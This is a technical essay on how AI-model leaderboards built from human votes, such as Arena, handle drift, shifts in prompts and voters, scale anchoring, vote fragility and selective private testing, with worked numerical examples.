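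Their Glicko, like that of Daynauth and colleagues, never increases a model's deviation. After 23,157 votes, its K would be about 0.03, far too small to follow a sudden change. Glicko's good result on Arena therefore comes from a version that treats strengths as constant. The table leaves out both a fixed-skill fit refitted as votes arrive and a Glicko that lets strengths change.

Even a complete table might not show which method follows changes best, because a change in one model barely affects the average loss. Suppose one of the 129 models had dropped 49 points halfway through its record, as GPT-4 appeared to do. If a driftless rating adjusted slowly, the average loss on that model's votes would rise by about 0.0025. But a typical model takes part in only 1.6% of all votes, so the overall loss would rise by 0.00004. About 13 models would have to change that much to produce a difference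 as large as the one between Elo and Glicko in the table. A fair test of tracking should score the changed models separately, in the weeks after each change.

### Do the votes show signs of change?

Tang and colleagues also tested whether the Bradley–Terry model, with constant strengths, describes the data. If it does, nothing beyond the strengths of two AI models can help predict a vote between them. They therefore added other information to the Bradley–Terry model and checked whether its predictions improved by more than chance would explain.

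For most games, the researchers estimated ratings from a random half of the record and added them as extra information when fitting the other half. This test rejected the Bradley–Terry model for chess, Go and tennis, but not for Arena. They could reject it for Arena when they instead added information that allowed an AI model to do especially well or badly against particular opponents. With so many votes, a test can detect very small departures from Bradley–Terry, and results from the cyclic version of Elo had shown that this one has almost no effect on predictions.

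Another of their tests, more relevant to change over time, added each model's running Elo rating just before the vote as extra information. If strengths were constant and the Bradley–Terry model held, this rating could not improve the predictions. It did improve them, both with a slow Elo (K equivalent to about 1.7) and with a faster one (K of about 14), and the probability of such a result by chance was below one in ten billion.

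The test statistic, 872 for the slower Elo, also gives a rough estimate of the size of the effect. Half of it is the total improvement in log-likelihood, which is about 0.0003 per vote over 1.49 million votes. That corresponds to corrections of about 8 points in the gap between two models, or about 12 points if the researchers used only half of the votes for this test, as they did in the others.

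These corrections are small, but as large as many of the gaps at the top of the leaderboard. The most natural explanation is that results for the same pair of names shifted over time. The test cannot show whether the models changed, because different prompts or voters could produce the same pattern. New opponents could also produce it if the Bradley–Terry model fits some pairs badly and the running rating adjusts to each AI model's current opponents.

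Shuffling can also test for change. If nothing about a record depends on time, the ratings from its true order should look like those from any random order. Tang and colleagues tried this on chess with 100 random orderings, and the ratings from the true order were a clear outlier (p = 0.01). This may reflect changes in who plays whom as well as in skill. The same check on Arena votes would take little extra work, since LMSYS has already shuffled its record 1,000 times.

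### Glicko-2 in order of time

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, come closest to testing a method that allows for change. (The lead author is not the Tang of the previous study.) They predicted votes in chronological order on three sets of Arena data. Their Glicko-2 lets each model's uncertainty grow with its volatility. The table shows how often each method predicted the winner, excluding draws.

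| Votes | Elo | Online Bradley–Terry | TrueSkill | Glicko-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24,000 on search agents | 60.67% | 64.61% | 64.69% | 65.34% |
| 30,000 on models that read images | 65.57% | 69.53% | 69.95% | 69.61% |

On a third set, with 106,000 votes on text models, TrueSkill predicted correctly 61.52% of the time, Glicko-2 61.26% and online Bradley–Terry 60.85%. When the methods also had to predict ties, Elo trailed the others by a median of 3.6 percentage points.

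This result mostly confirms that Elo needs a well-chosen K, rather than showing that Elo is a poor method for rating AI models. The "online Bradley–Terry" method in this study is a form of Elo, not a fixed-skill fit. After every vote, it updates both ratings by a constant times S − E, which is Elo's formula on a different scale. It differs from Elo only in the size of the step and in how it treats ties, which move the ratings twice as far relative to a win or loss than in Elo. Those two settings account for the whole difference of about 4 percentage points between the first two columns.

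Letting strengths change did not clearly make Glicko-2 more accurate. It was the most accurate method on search agents, but TrueSkill was more accurate than Glicko-2 on the other two sets. This is only weak evidence that strengths changed little, because Glicko-2's flexibility also adds noise, which could cancel out the benefit of tracking real changes. Comparing the same Glicko-2 with and without volatility would separate the two effects.

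*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* is mainly about ties, which made up 30–40% of the votes. In Elo, a tie pulls two ratings together because the algorithm treats it as evidence that the models are equally strong. When the researchers skipped the rating update after ties but still had each method predict them, accuracy rose in relative terms by 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for online Bradley–Terry, 0.7% for Glicko-2 and 0.5% for TrueSkill. Skipping the same number of updates at random made almost no difference.

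Ties seem to depend more on the prompt than on the models. The researchers had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 prompts for difficulty and subjectivity. Ties were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the models' ratings hardly mattered. Even among the tenth of votes with the largest gaps, ties were only 4–11% less likely. A tie on an easy question gives little information about which model is stronger, yet in all the usual systems it lowers the higher-rated model's rating.

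### Current practice

Arena confirmed in April 2026 that its public code still produces its rankings, and *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) notes in a footnote that this code assumes static models. Other projects that collect human votes have followed Arena. *SciArena* (2025), which compares answers about the scientific literature, chose the fixed-skill fit because online Elo can depend on the order of the votes.

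*RSI Arena* (2026) also uses Arena's method but fits its two stages separately, one with 795 votes and the other with 1,096. This keeps votes in one stage from affecting ratings in the other, but it makes the ratings less precise. A model that appeared in 200 of those votes would have a standard error of about 25 points.

*Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (March 2026) includes methods with drift in its comparison, among them a Glicko whose deviation can grow between periods and a TrueSkill with a term for changing skill. However, its matches come from benchmark questions instead of human votes. A model beats another if it answers a question correctly and the other does not. The order of the questions is unrelated to any change in the models, so a method that follows change can only add noise.

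None of these studies takes human votes in chronological order and compares a regularly updated fixed-skill fit with a version of Glicko that allows skill to drift. Arena publishes its code and some of its data, so outside researchers could attempt this comparison. They would need to know when the models changed and have enough released votes from before and after each change.

Researchers also assume constant strength when studying other questions. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), which examines how people's standards have risen, estimates one rating per model from 1,795,852 Arena votes and holds it fixed throughout. As a check, it also estimates ratings from alternate calendar weeks, and its result on which answer voters prefer stays the same. This check guards well against using the same votes twice, but it doesn't test whether the models stayed constant, because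 both sets of weeks span the same months and would give similar ratings even if every model had changed halfway through.

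## What happens when prompts or judges change and the models do not?

An arena rating averages over prompts and voters, so it can change even when the models don't. Suppose model A leads model B by 60 points on coding prompts and trails by 20 points on everyday chat. If 30% of votes are on coding prompts, A's expected win rate is 0.3 × 58.5% + 0.7 × 47.1% = 50.6%, a lead of about 4 points. If coding rises to 50% of votes, A's win rate rises to 52.8% and its lead to about 20 points.

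For leads this small the Bradley–Terry curve is almost straight, which gives a shortcut:

change in overall lead ≈ change in share × difference between the two category leads

Here the share changes by 0.20 and the category leads differ by 80 points, so A gains 16 points on B.

Online Elo and Glicko with drift would both raise A and lower B as the extra coding votes arrived. They would treat the shift as a change in skill, because skill is the only thing in their formulas that can change. A fixed-skill fit would average the two periods. With equal numbers of votes before and after the shift, it would put A about 12 points ahead, which is correct for a mix with 40% coding prompts, but neither period had that mix.

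Whether Elo's response is a mistake depends on what the rating is for. A reader who wants to know which model today's voters prefer needs the 20-point figure, but it would mislead a developer who wants to know whether A has improved.

### Which shifts cancel?

Only differences between ratings affect predictions, so a change in prompts or judges that helps or hurts all models equally does not change them. If harder prompts weaken A and B by the same amount, A's lead stays the same. The lead changes if the new prompts suit one model better than the other.

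A shift can also shrink all the rating gaps without changing the order. This has probably happened on Arena as voters have become harder to please. Besides picking a winner or a tie, they can vote that both answers are bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* examines 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models with fixed versions. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose in each of 14 pairs that met often in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. But when voters picked a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model about as often at the end of the period as at the start.

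In the researchers' own ratings, a "both are bad" vote counts as half a win for each model. Suppose a model wins 66.5% of decisive votes, the average for the stronger model in 2024, and decisive votes fall from 70% to 56% of the total, which is roughly what happened that year. Even if neither model changes, the stronger model's expected score falls from 61.6% to 59.2%, and its lead shrinks from 82 points to 65.

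The finding that preferences stayed stable is also too imprecise for ranking models at the top of a leaderboard. The 95% interval for the change in the stronger model's share in 2024 runs from −1.9 to +1.9 percentage points, or about 15 rating points in either direction. Because the estimate pools many model pairs, one model's gains could hide another's losses.

### How much have the prompts changed?

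Arena's prompt mix has shifted as much as the one in the coding example. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), prompts in languages other than English grew from 23.9% of the total in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Russian went from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. Chinese reached 16.4% in March 2024, when Arena introduced a Chinese leaderboard, and fell back to 6.2% by January 2025. If a model's lead over a rival is 80 points larger in other languages than in English, the overall growth in non-English prompts adds about 16 points to its combined lead.

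Models' strengths vary by topic. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) sorted 135,634 Arena votes from April to July 2025 by topic. About 30% of the prompts were on software and AI development. They then ranked 53 models by win rate within each of 53 topics. The rankings for home maintenance and for servers and storage correlated with the overall ranking at above 0.93, compared with 0.70 for web front ends and 0.60 for data processing and analysis.

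None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. MiniMax-M1, an open-weight Chinese model, was 19th overall and first in maths, where it won 138 votes and lost 30. Some of the variation between topics is due to chance, since an average topic had only about 97 votes per model, which gives a standard error of 35 rating points. But MiniMax-M1's win rate in maths was more than eight standard errors from its win rate on other topics, which is too large a difference to be chance.

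### How much do voters differ?

New voters can change ratings just as new prompts can. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to compare 28 models. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first in the US and second in Britain among people aged 18 to 34, but fifth in the US and tenth in Britain among those aged 55 and over. If an arena's voters became older on average, Magistral would probably lose points.

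These differences may not be purely a matter of taste, because participants chose their own topics and older people may have asked about different things. Arena has the same difficulty, because new voters bring new requests. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) compared English prompts that people had sent to a free chatbot, using a similarity measure that is close to 1 for matching sets of prompts and close to 0 for very different ones. Sets from different times scored 0.54 on average, and sets from different regions scored only 0.05. An arena's prompt mix may therefore change more when it becomes popular in a new country than it would in a year with the same users.

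*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) also reports substantial disagreement between groups in Arena's data over which of two models is better.

Some votes contain little information about the models. Jung and colleagues found more than 1,000 prompts that were just greetings, such as "hi there". The answers often hardly differed, yet voters picked a winner 79% of the time. In maths comparisons where only one answer was correct, voters chose it 74% of the time. If more prompts were greetings, or questions whose answers voters cannot check, win rates would move closer to 50% and the rating gaps between models would shrink.

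### Why votes alone cannot show the cause

In the coding example, A's lead over B grew because the prompts changed. A's developer could have produced the same lead by making A 16 points stronger on every kind of prompt:

| | Coding share | A's lead on coding | A's lead on chat | A's overall lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 30% | 60 | −20 | 4 |
| More coding prompts | 50% | 60 | −20 | 20 |
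| A improves | 30% | 76 | −4 | 20 |

A record of wins and losses gives only the last column. Both explanations imply the same win rate, so no rating method can be used to tell them apart from this record alone, however many votes it contains. Statisticians call this an identification problem. LMSYS faced it in 2023, when it could not at first rule out that its users had changed rather than GPT-4.

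Other models' results can help explain why a model's rating changed. If the ratings of all the models that are good at coding rise in the same week, the prompts have probably changed. But if model A is the only one that is unusually good at coding, more coding prompts will raise only A's rating, just as an update to A would.

Four kinds of extra information can help.

**Category labels** let the operator compare A's lead within each category. A's lead on coding stays at 60 points if only the mix of categories has changed, but rises to 76 if A has improved. Telling these cases apart at the 95% level takes about 3,600 coding votes before the change and 3,600 after. Labels do not show changes within a category, such as a move from short scripts to whole websites.

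**Repeated prompts** keep the request constant, and Arena has many of them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* examines 197,217 single-turn conversations from November 2024 to April 2025. Removing duplicates eliminated an average of 20% of the prompts, and 7.3% of those from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. However, popular prompts are often unusual. Jung and colleagues found 205 versions of a question asking how many r's are in "strawberry". Developers can also train their models on prompts they expect to see again.

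**Judge identities** let researchers compare the same person's votes at different times. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* followed 24,508 voter identifiers, derived from network addresses, for at least a month each. Within the same identifier, "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 percentage points a month, so stricter newcomers cannot fully explain the rise. Newcomers were also getting stricter, as their first votes were 1.25 points more likely to be "both are bad" for each month later they arrived. There is much less data on particular pairs of models, since only 1,292 identifiers judged the same pair more than a month apart.

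Frozen models show whether something other than the models has changed. Among 18 frozen models with many votes, "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.40 points a month, and the rise was significant for 17 of them. Viewed one at a time, nearly all of them seemed to be getting worse. Subtracting the monthly change estimated from pairs that did not include the model in question reduced the average rise to 0.19 points.

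This correction removes only the changes that the frozen models share. If coding prompts become more common and no frozen model is unusually good or bad at coding, the gaps between frozen models stay the same while A rises. The frozen models therefore need different strengths.

### Fixing the prompt mix

If prompts have category labels, an operator can rate models separately on coding and chat and combine the ratings with fixed weights. With weights of 30% for coding and 70% for chat, A leads B by 4 points both before and after the coding boom. The weighting reduces precision only slightly. If A has 10,000 votes, split evenly between coding and chat, its weighted rating has a standard error of 3.7 points, compared with 3.5 if the votes were split 30/70.

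Difficulty labels must mean the same thing over time. LMSYS had one AI model label every prompt in its record against the same written criteria, so prompts from 2023 and 2024 are comparable.

Narrow categories give a more exact correction but less precise ratings. Maths accounted for about 6% of the prompts that Jung and colleagues studied. At that share, a model with 10,000 votes would have only 600 in maths, which would give its maths rating a 95% interval of ±28 points. Results can also vary within maths. MiniMax-M1 won 82% of its decisive maths votes overall but 95% of those on algebra questions, so a shift from other maths towards algebra would raise its maths rating.

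Someone also has to choose the weights. Jung and colleagues built a tool that lets users set their own, so a company making a tutoring app can leave out software prompts. This gives a ranking for a stated purpose, but it does not determine which mix of prompts a public leaderboard should use.

### Adjusting for style

Voters also respond to how an answer looks. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the group asked why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low. It adjusted the ratings for length and formatting, and the order changed. Arena lists the features in this first version as the length of the answer and its numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. Each feature gets a column in the regression, so that

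log-odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + β · (difference in length) + similar terms

where β measures how much voters favour longer answers. Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, extended the method to emotional tone. Scale's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, which describes another leaderboard based on human votes, also adjusts for loading time. That can change with the load on a server while the model stays the same.

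Adjusting for length works well for comparing a wordy model with a terse one while voters' tastes are stable. Suppose A's answers are 200 words longer than B's, and voters' preference for length adds 15 points to A's lead. The adjustment subtracts those 15 points. If voters then tire of long answers and the bonus falls to 5 points, A's unadjusted lead falls by 10 points. A fit with one length coefficient, β, for the whole record subtracts the same amount before and after the change, so the adjusted lead also falls by 10 points. To remove the shift, the operator needs to fit a separate β for each period.

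A single β also assumes that length has the same appeal on every prompt. Jung and colleagues found that when voters chose a winner between two correct maths answers, about half of the winning answers stood out for being concise and about half for elaborating. An answer may also be longer because it covers more, and the adjustment then removes part of a real advantage.

### Estimating each judge's reliability

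If careless voters become more common, rating gaps between models shrink. Suppose A leads B by 100 points and wins 64% of votes. If a fifth of voters start choosing at random, A's win rate falls to 61% and its lead to 79 points.

The am-ELO method of Liu and colleagues addresses this by giving each judge k a reliability θ_k, which multiplies the difference between the ratings. On a scale where a typical judge has θ = 1,

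P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−θ_k · (R_A − R_B)/400))

With a 100-point lead, A wins 64% of a typical judge's votes, 57% if the judge's reliability θ is 0.5 and 50% if it is 0. A judge with a negative θ tends to vote against the overall ranking. The method estimates ratings and reliabilities together. Reversing the sign of every one would fit the votes equally well, so Liu and colleagues require the reliabilities to add up to a positive number, which in effect assumes that most people vote in good faith.

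In the tests with altered votes, the method identified the affected judges with an F1 score of at least 0.9. On the original votes, its mean squared error was 0.1208, only slightly below the fixed-skill fit's 0.1234.

The method needs many votes per judge, but most Arena visitors cast few. Liu and colleagues began with 33,000 votes from 13,000 network addresses. Only 42 judges had cast at least 50 votes, and together they cast 13% of the votes.

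Reliability here also means agreement with the majority. If a younger majority prefers A and an older minority prefers B, the method can treat the older voters as unreliable and reduce their influence. If older voters later become the majority, the weights and the ranking can both reverse. Each judge's θ is also constant, so the method cannot represent a judge whose standards change.

Petrova and colleagues treat disagreement as a difference in taste instead. They estimate an overall strength for each AI model, with adjustments for the voter's age, ethnicity and politics, and then weight the groups to match census figures. A change in the mix of voters' ages therefore has little effect on the overall ranking, but a change in what people of a given age prefer still affects it.

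### How few votes can change first place?

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, then removed the most influential votes and refitted the ratings to check the result. Removing two of 57,477 Arena votes was enough to put GPT-4-0125-preview ahead of GPT-4-1106-preview. Both votes were upsets. GPT-4-0125-preview had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th, according to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*.

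The result mainly shows how close the two models were. The 64 models in this set averaged about 1,800 votes each. For a model with that many votes, removing a loss in a vote it had a 90% chance of winning raises its rating by about 695 × 0.9/1,800 = 0.35 points. Two such removals add 0.7 points, so the leaders were probably within about a point of each other, while the standard error of a typical rating was 8 points. In the coding example, A's lead would move by a point if the share of coding prompts rose by just over one percentage point.

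Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, tested other changes on the same votes. In their search, removing five votes or reversing three changed the top model. Neither search tries every combination, so a smaller set may exist. The researchers also set a stricter test, in which the lower of two neighbouring models must overtake the other and their confidence intervals must no longer overlap. Across seven datasets, including basketball and tennis results, this took about 13 times as many changes on average as overtaking alone. For example, swapping 22nd and 23rd place on Arena took 19 removals instead of two.

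Random changes had almost no effect, even 30 at a time. A shift in prompts or voters falls between a random change and a targeted one. Nobody picks the votes for maximum effect, but if coding prompts become more common, the extra votes tend to favour the same models.

Huang and colleagues had to remove 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%, to change the leader on MT-Bench, and they suggest that its expert judges and carefully written questions made it more robust. The leader's margin probably helped too, since they also found that rankings with larger gaps were harder to overturn. Removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games, which involve no prompts or voters, changed the top team.

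### Replacing an AI judge

Some leaderboards use an AI model as the judge, and its developer may replace it with a newer version. This is easier to handle than a change in human voters, because the operator can record the date and have both versions judge the same saved answers. Any difference beyond the judges' random variation then comes from the new version. The operator can then rejudge the whole record with the new version, which judges old and new models by the same standard.

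Human voters cannot go back to judging as they did in 2023, but an operator can track changes in preferences from now on by repeatedly showing new voters the same saved pairs of answers. The models and prompts behind those answers are fixed, so they cannot be the reason for any change.

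## How do arrivals, withdrawals and selective testing of models affect the scale?

In March 2024 Arena rated two early versions of GPT-4 at 1185 and 1158. In mid-November 2026 the leader, at 1526, was 250 points ahead of an early version of GPT-4, which puts that version at about 1276. Its rating had risen by at least 91 points, although nothing suggests that the model improved. The scale probably shifted instead. Arena has changed how it computes ratings since 2024, and votes determine only the differences between ratings. Scores from different years therefore may not be comparable.

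### Where the zero point comes from

bryanyzhu (2024), in *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system*, reproduces Arena's fitting code of the time, which has 1000 as its default starting rating. This number is arbitrary, so an operator has to hold the scale in place with a fixed average or an anchor model.

If the average rating is held fixed, existing ratings shift whenever the set of models changes. If five newcomers joined 422 models and were each 300 points above the average, every older model would lose about 3.5 points. Fixing the rating of one anchor model instead avoids this, but only if that model stays the same. If its provider quietly makes it 20 points weaker, every other model will eventually seem to have gained 20 points.

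Cao and Zhao (2025), in *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need*, measured how much adding one model changed the other models' scores. Eleven models debated the answers to exam questions, and GPT-4o, rather than people, judged the debates. Cao and Zhao then added a twelfth model, a fine-tuned copy of Llama 3.1 8B, and recalculated the scores with both Bradley–Terry and TrueSkill.

| | Bradley–Terry before | Bradley–Terry after | TrueSkill before | TrueSkill after |
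|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 1963 | 1981 | 492.0 | 489.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1881 | 1904 | 468.1 | 468.2 |
| DeepSeek's lead | 82 | 77 | 23.9 | 21.2 |

When a twelfth model was added, the Bradley–Terry scores of the other eleven all rose, by 18 to 28 points. The scores average 1500 both before and after the addition. Because the newcomer scored 1244, the others had to rise by an average of 23.5 points to maintain that average, and nine of them rose by 23 or 24. This common shift is harmless because it leaves the gaps between models unchanged. Cao and Zhao conclude that TrueSkill is more stable, since none of its scores moved by more than 2.6 points, but their comparison counts the common shift as instability.

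Only two models moved noticeably relative to the rest. DeepSeek V3 fell by about 5 points, and the original Llama 3.1 8B rose by about 5. TrueSkill's scores cover a range less than a quarter as wide as Bradley–Terry's, so the same relative change is fewer points under TrueSkill. DeepSeek's lead over Claude shrank by 6% under Bradley–Terry and by 11% under TrueSkill, so TrueSkill was less stable by this measure.

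### Why chess ratings do not compare eras

Bobby Fischer's rating peaked at 2785 in 1972 and Magnus Carlsen's at 2882 in 2014. Each rating compares a player with his contemporaries, and the scale may have moved in the 42 years between the two peaks. The 97-point gap therefore does not support the usual forecast, which would give Carlsen an expected score of 64% against Fischer.

The scale can move when players join or leave. If everyone has the same K, Elo only passes points between players, so the total changes only through arrivals and departures. Suppose a junior rated 1200 joins a pool of 100 chess players and improves to 1800. The extra 600 points come from the other players, who lose 6 each on average. If the junior then quits, those points leave the pool for good. The others have lower ratings although they play as well as before, which is deflation. Inflation happens when players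 join with ratings that are too high, lose points to the others and quit. Someone who enters at 1500 and leaves at 1200 adds 300 points to the pool.

FIDE's larger K for juniors reduces deflation. A junior with K = 40 who gains 600 points takes only 300 from opponents with K = 20. The larger K did not prevent deflation among weaker players, and in March 2024 FIDE raised the ratings of players below 2000 by 40% of their distance from 2000, so a player rated 1500 moved to 1700.

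Ratings on an AI leaderboard that used online Elo would tend to deflate, since new models are usually stronger than the existing ones. In a pool of 100 models with an average rating of 1000, a new model that enters at 1000 but is really 200 points better than average would take about 2 points from each of the others as it rises. After 50 such arrivals, a model with unchanged weights would have lost about 80 points, even if it still beat all its old rivals as often as before. Glicko doesn't keep the total constant, but its formulas don't prevent the overall rating level from drifting either.

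### How old and new models are linked

A retired model and a new one never face each other, so the fixed-skill fit compares them through models that have faced both. If ten such models each have 1,000 votes against the old model and 1,000 against the new one, the standard error of the gap is 347 × √(2/10,000), or about 5 points. If eight of the ten retire before the new model arrives, the standard error rises to 11 points. If the two models share no opponents, the fit has to compare them through a chain of models in which each has faced the next. With four links of 2,000 votes each, the standard error is 16 points.

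In August 2025 Arena explained that it still counts votes against models no longer on the leaderboard, because they help to measure the models that remain. The fit can also revise a retired model's rating when later votes show that its old opponents were stronger or weaker than they seemed. Online Elo and Glicko leave that rating at its last value even as the scale shifts.

If no chain of comparisons connects two groups of models, their relative position is arbitrary, since adding 500 points to every model in one group would fit the votes equally well. Even when all the models are connected, the ratings are finite only if, however the models are split into two groups, each group has at least one win against the other. If a new generation won every vote against the old one, for example, the best-fitting gap between them would be infinite.

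*The Leaderboard Illusion* simulates 2,000 comparisons among seven models of known strength. The fitted ratings ranked all seven correctly when any two models could be compared, but misplaced four when only certain pairs could be. The researchers warn that withdrawing models could fragment Arena's record in this way, but they do not show that this has happened.

The other simulation combines a withdrawal with a change in prompts. Four models compete on two kinds of task, and the votes shift from mostly the first kind to mostly the second. Model B beats model D 90% of the time on the first kind but only 20% on the second. If D stays, the shift raises its rating. If D leaves halfway, the final ranking places A and D lower, and B and C higher, than it would if all four stayed.

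This shows that withdrawing a model can change the order of the remaining models as well as its own position. The effect may usually be a different size, because the change here from 90% to 20% is so large a swing, at more than 600 points. In the earlier coding example, if model A had been withdrawn before coding prompts became more common, its lead over B would have stayed 16 points too low for the new prompts.

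The researchers found that Arena had stopped, or almost stopped, showing voters 205 of 243 public models, though its code listed only 47 as retired. It had done this to 88% of models with open weights, 89% of fully open-source ones and 80% of proprietary ones. Arena replied that it would explain its retirement rules more clearly and mark which models it had retired.

### When the pairings reverse the order

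More votes cannot repair a ranking if the wrong pairs meet. In the five-player example of Tang and colleagues, mentioned earlier, player 1 is the best and player 5 the worst, and a better player always does at least as well as a worse one against any third player. Only four of the ten possible pairs ever play:

| Pair | Win rate of the better player | Lead this implies, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 against 2 | 99% | 798 |
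| 2 against 4 | 70% | 147 |
| 4 against 5 | 51% | 7 |
| 3 against 5 | 99% | 798 |

The fit can match all four results exactly. It puts player 2 at 147 + 7 = 154 points above player 5, and player 3 at 798 points above player 5. Player 3's 644-point lead over player 2 implies a 98% chance of beating them, but the true chance is 40%.

The error arises because these players do not follow the Bradley–Terry model. Player 2 would beat player 5 in 99% of games, far more often than a 154-point lead implies, but the two never play each other. Confidence intervals do not reveal this error. In a simulation of 10,000 games, Tang and colleagues found 90% intervals that placed player 2 roughly 125 to 203 points above player 5, and player 3 roughly 726 to 813 points above player 5.

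They also prove that the problem disappears if the operator chooses the two opponents independently of each other. The fitted order then matches the order of average win rates, which is correct for players like these. Some players can appear more often than others, as long as strong players don't meet strong opponents especially often.

In the Arena votes that Tang and colleagues studied, the strengths of the two opponents had a correlation of 0.37, close to the 0.40 they found in online chess, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover Arena. A reversal as large as the one in the example is still unlikely there, because the votes average about 180 per pair and ratings predicted them slightly better than each pair's own history did.

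In July 2025 Arena began to give more weight to votes on pairs that are compared less often. It now says that its scores stay unbiased however it chooses the pairs. Reweighting helps when some pairs meet much more often than others, though it widens the confidence intervals. But it cannot supply results for pairs that never meet. It would change nothing in the five-player example, because the fit matches all four results exactly whatever the weights.

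### Testing many versions and releasing one

A developer can ask Arena to test unreleased versions of a model under anonymous names, then use the scores to decide which version to release. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that Meta tested 27 private versions in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4. Google tested 10 between January and March. The researchers identified the developers mainly by asking the anonymous models who had made them, so the counts are approximate. They argue that only a few companies knew they could do this, and that the practice inflates those companies' scores.

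Arena replied that any developer may test as many versions as its capacity allows, and that it had published this policy in March 2024. It added that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. (Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with these companies. They say that the versions Cohere tested in that period were part of their experiment.)

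Selective testing affects scores through both luck and real differences between versions. To isolate luck, suppose that all the versions are identical. Each version's measured rating is its true strength plus a random error, with a standard deviation of 347/√n after n votes. The developer picks the version with the highest rating, which probably has a positive error. The expected error of the chosen version is 0.56 standard deviations with two versions, 1.54 with ten and 2.25 with 50.

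| Identical versions tested | Expected luck after 1,000 votes each | After 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 |

Arena ran its own simulation based on real votes and estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. That is close to the 14 points in the table, and ties may account for the difference. Arena calls such gains minimal. They are small compared with the whole scale, but 11 points is more than the 7-point gap between first and second place on 22 November 2026.

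*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports much larger gains from its own simulation, but its figures conflict. It gives about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical reply to an earlier version of the simulation, objects that the result depends on how different the researchers assumed the versions to be. It also argues that choosing a version that is really better is legitimate, because a benchmark is partly meant to help people find the best model.

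The arithmetic supports Arena on the first point. For the best of 20 versions to score 50 points above average, the scores must have a standard deviation of about 27 points. After 3,000 votes, luck contributes a standard deviation of 6 points, so nearly all of the spread must come from real differences between the versions. About 47 of the 50 points would be a real advantage with Arena's voters, and the other 3 would be luck.

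Even when Arena's voters really do prefer a model, its rating can mislead readers if the public version is different. In 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick that differed from the one whose weights it published. Arena described the entered version as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). Extra votes on the customized version, however many, would not have revealed the strength of the published one. Arena then added the published version to the leaderboard and changed its rules.

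The researchers also tried private testing themselves, submitting the same Aya-Vision-8B checkpoint twice. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Arena objected, correctly, that the confidence intervals overlap. The 17-point gap is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 15 points, so it is normal for identical models. But the same uncertainty lets a developer gain about 6 points on average by always reporting the better of two identical copies.

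Two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models ranked between them. The 38-point gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so it probably reflects some real difference between the versions as well as luck.

### How quickly the luck fades

After the release, the chosen version receives fresh votes that played no part in its selection. In a fixed-skill fit, the old votes keep their full weight and the fresh ones dilute them. If the version was chosen after n votes and then receives m more, the luck shrinks by the factor

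n / (n + m)

In online Elo, each vote multiplies the luck by 1 − Kq/4, as it does any other error, but the luck starts out larger because of Elo's permanent noise (19 points at K = 4). The table shows the expected luck of the best of 50 identical versions, each with 3,000 votes when selected.

| Fresh votes | Fixed-skill fit | Online Elo, K = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 points | 42 points |
| 120 | 14 | 21 |
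| 480 | 12 | 3 |
| 3,000 | 7 | 0 |
| 27,000 | 1.4 | 0 |

Elo removes the effect of a lucky selection within several hundred votes, but it also creates another opportunity for selection, because a developer could withdraw a model just after a run of good results and keep its peak rating. Chess players can similarly protect a high rating by not playing.

In a fixed-skill fit, the selection bias shrinks more slowly than Arena suggests when it says the bias "vanishes rapidly" as fresh votes arrive. In 2025 Arena planned that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. If the first 3,000 votes still count, an initial 11 points of luck would have shrunk only to 6.6 by then. Using only the fresh votes would remove the luck, and the rating would have a standard error of about 8 points.

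### Unequal sampling and access to votes

Arena shows some models to voters much more often than others. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that, on their busiest days in early 2025, one OpenAI model and one Google model each took part in up to 34% of comparisons, while the maximum for any model from Reka, a smaller company, was 3.3%. Ten times as many votes make a model's confidence interval about a third as wide, but they do not raise its expected rating if the Bradley–Terry model holds. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience.

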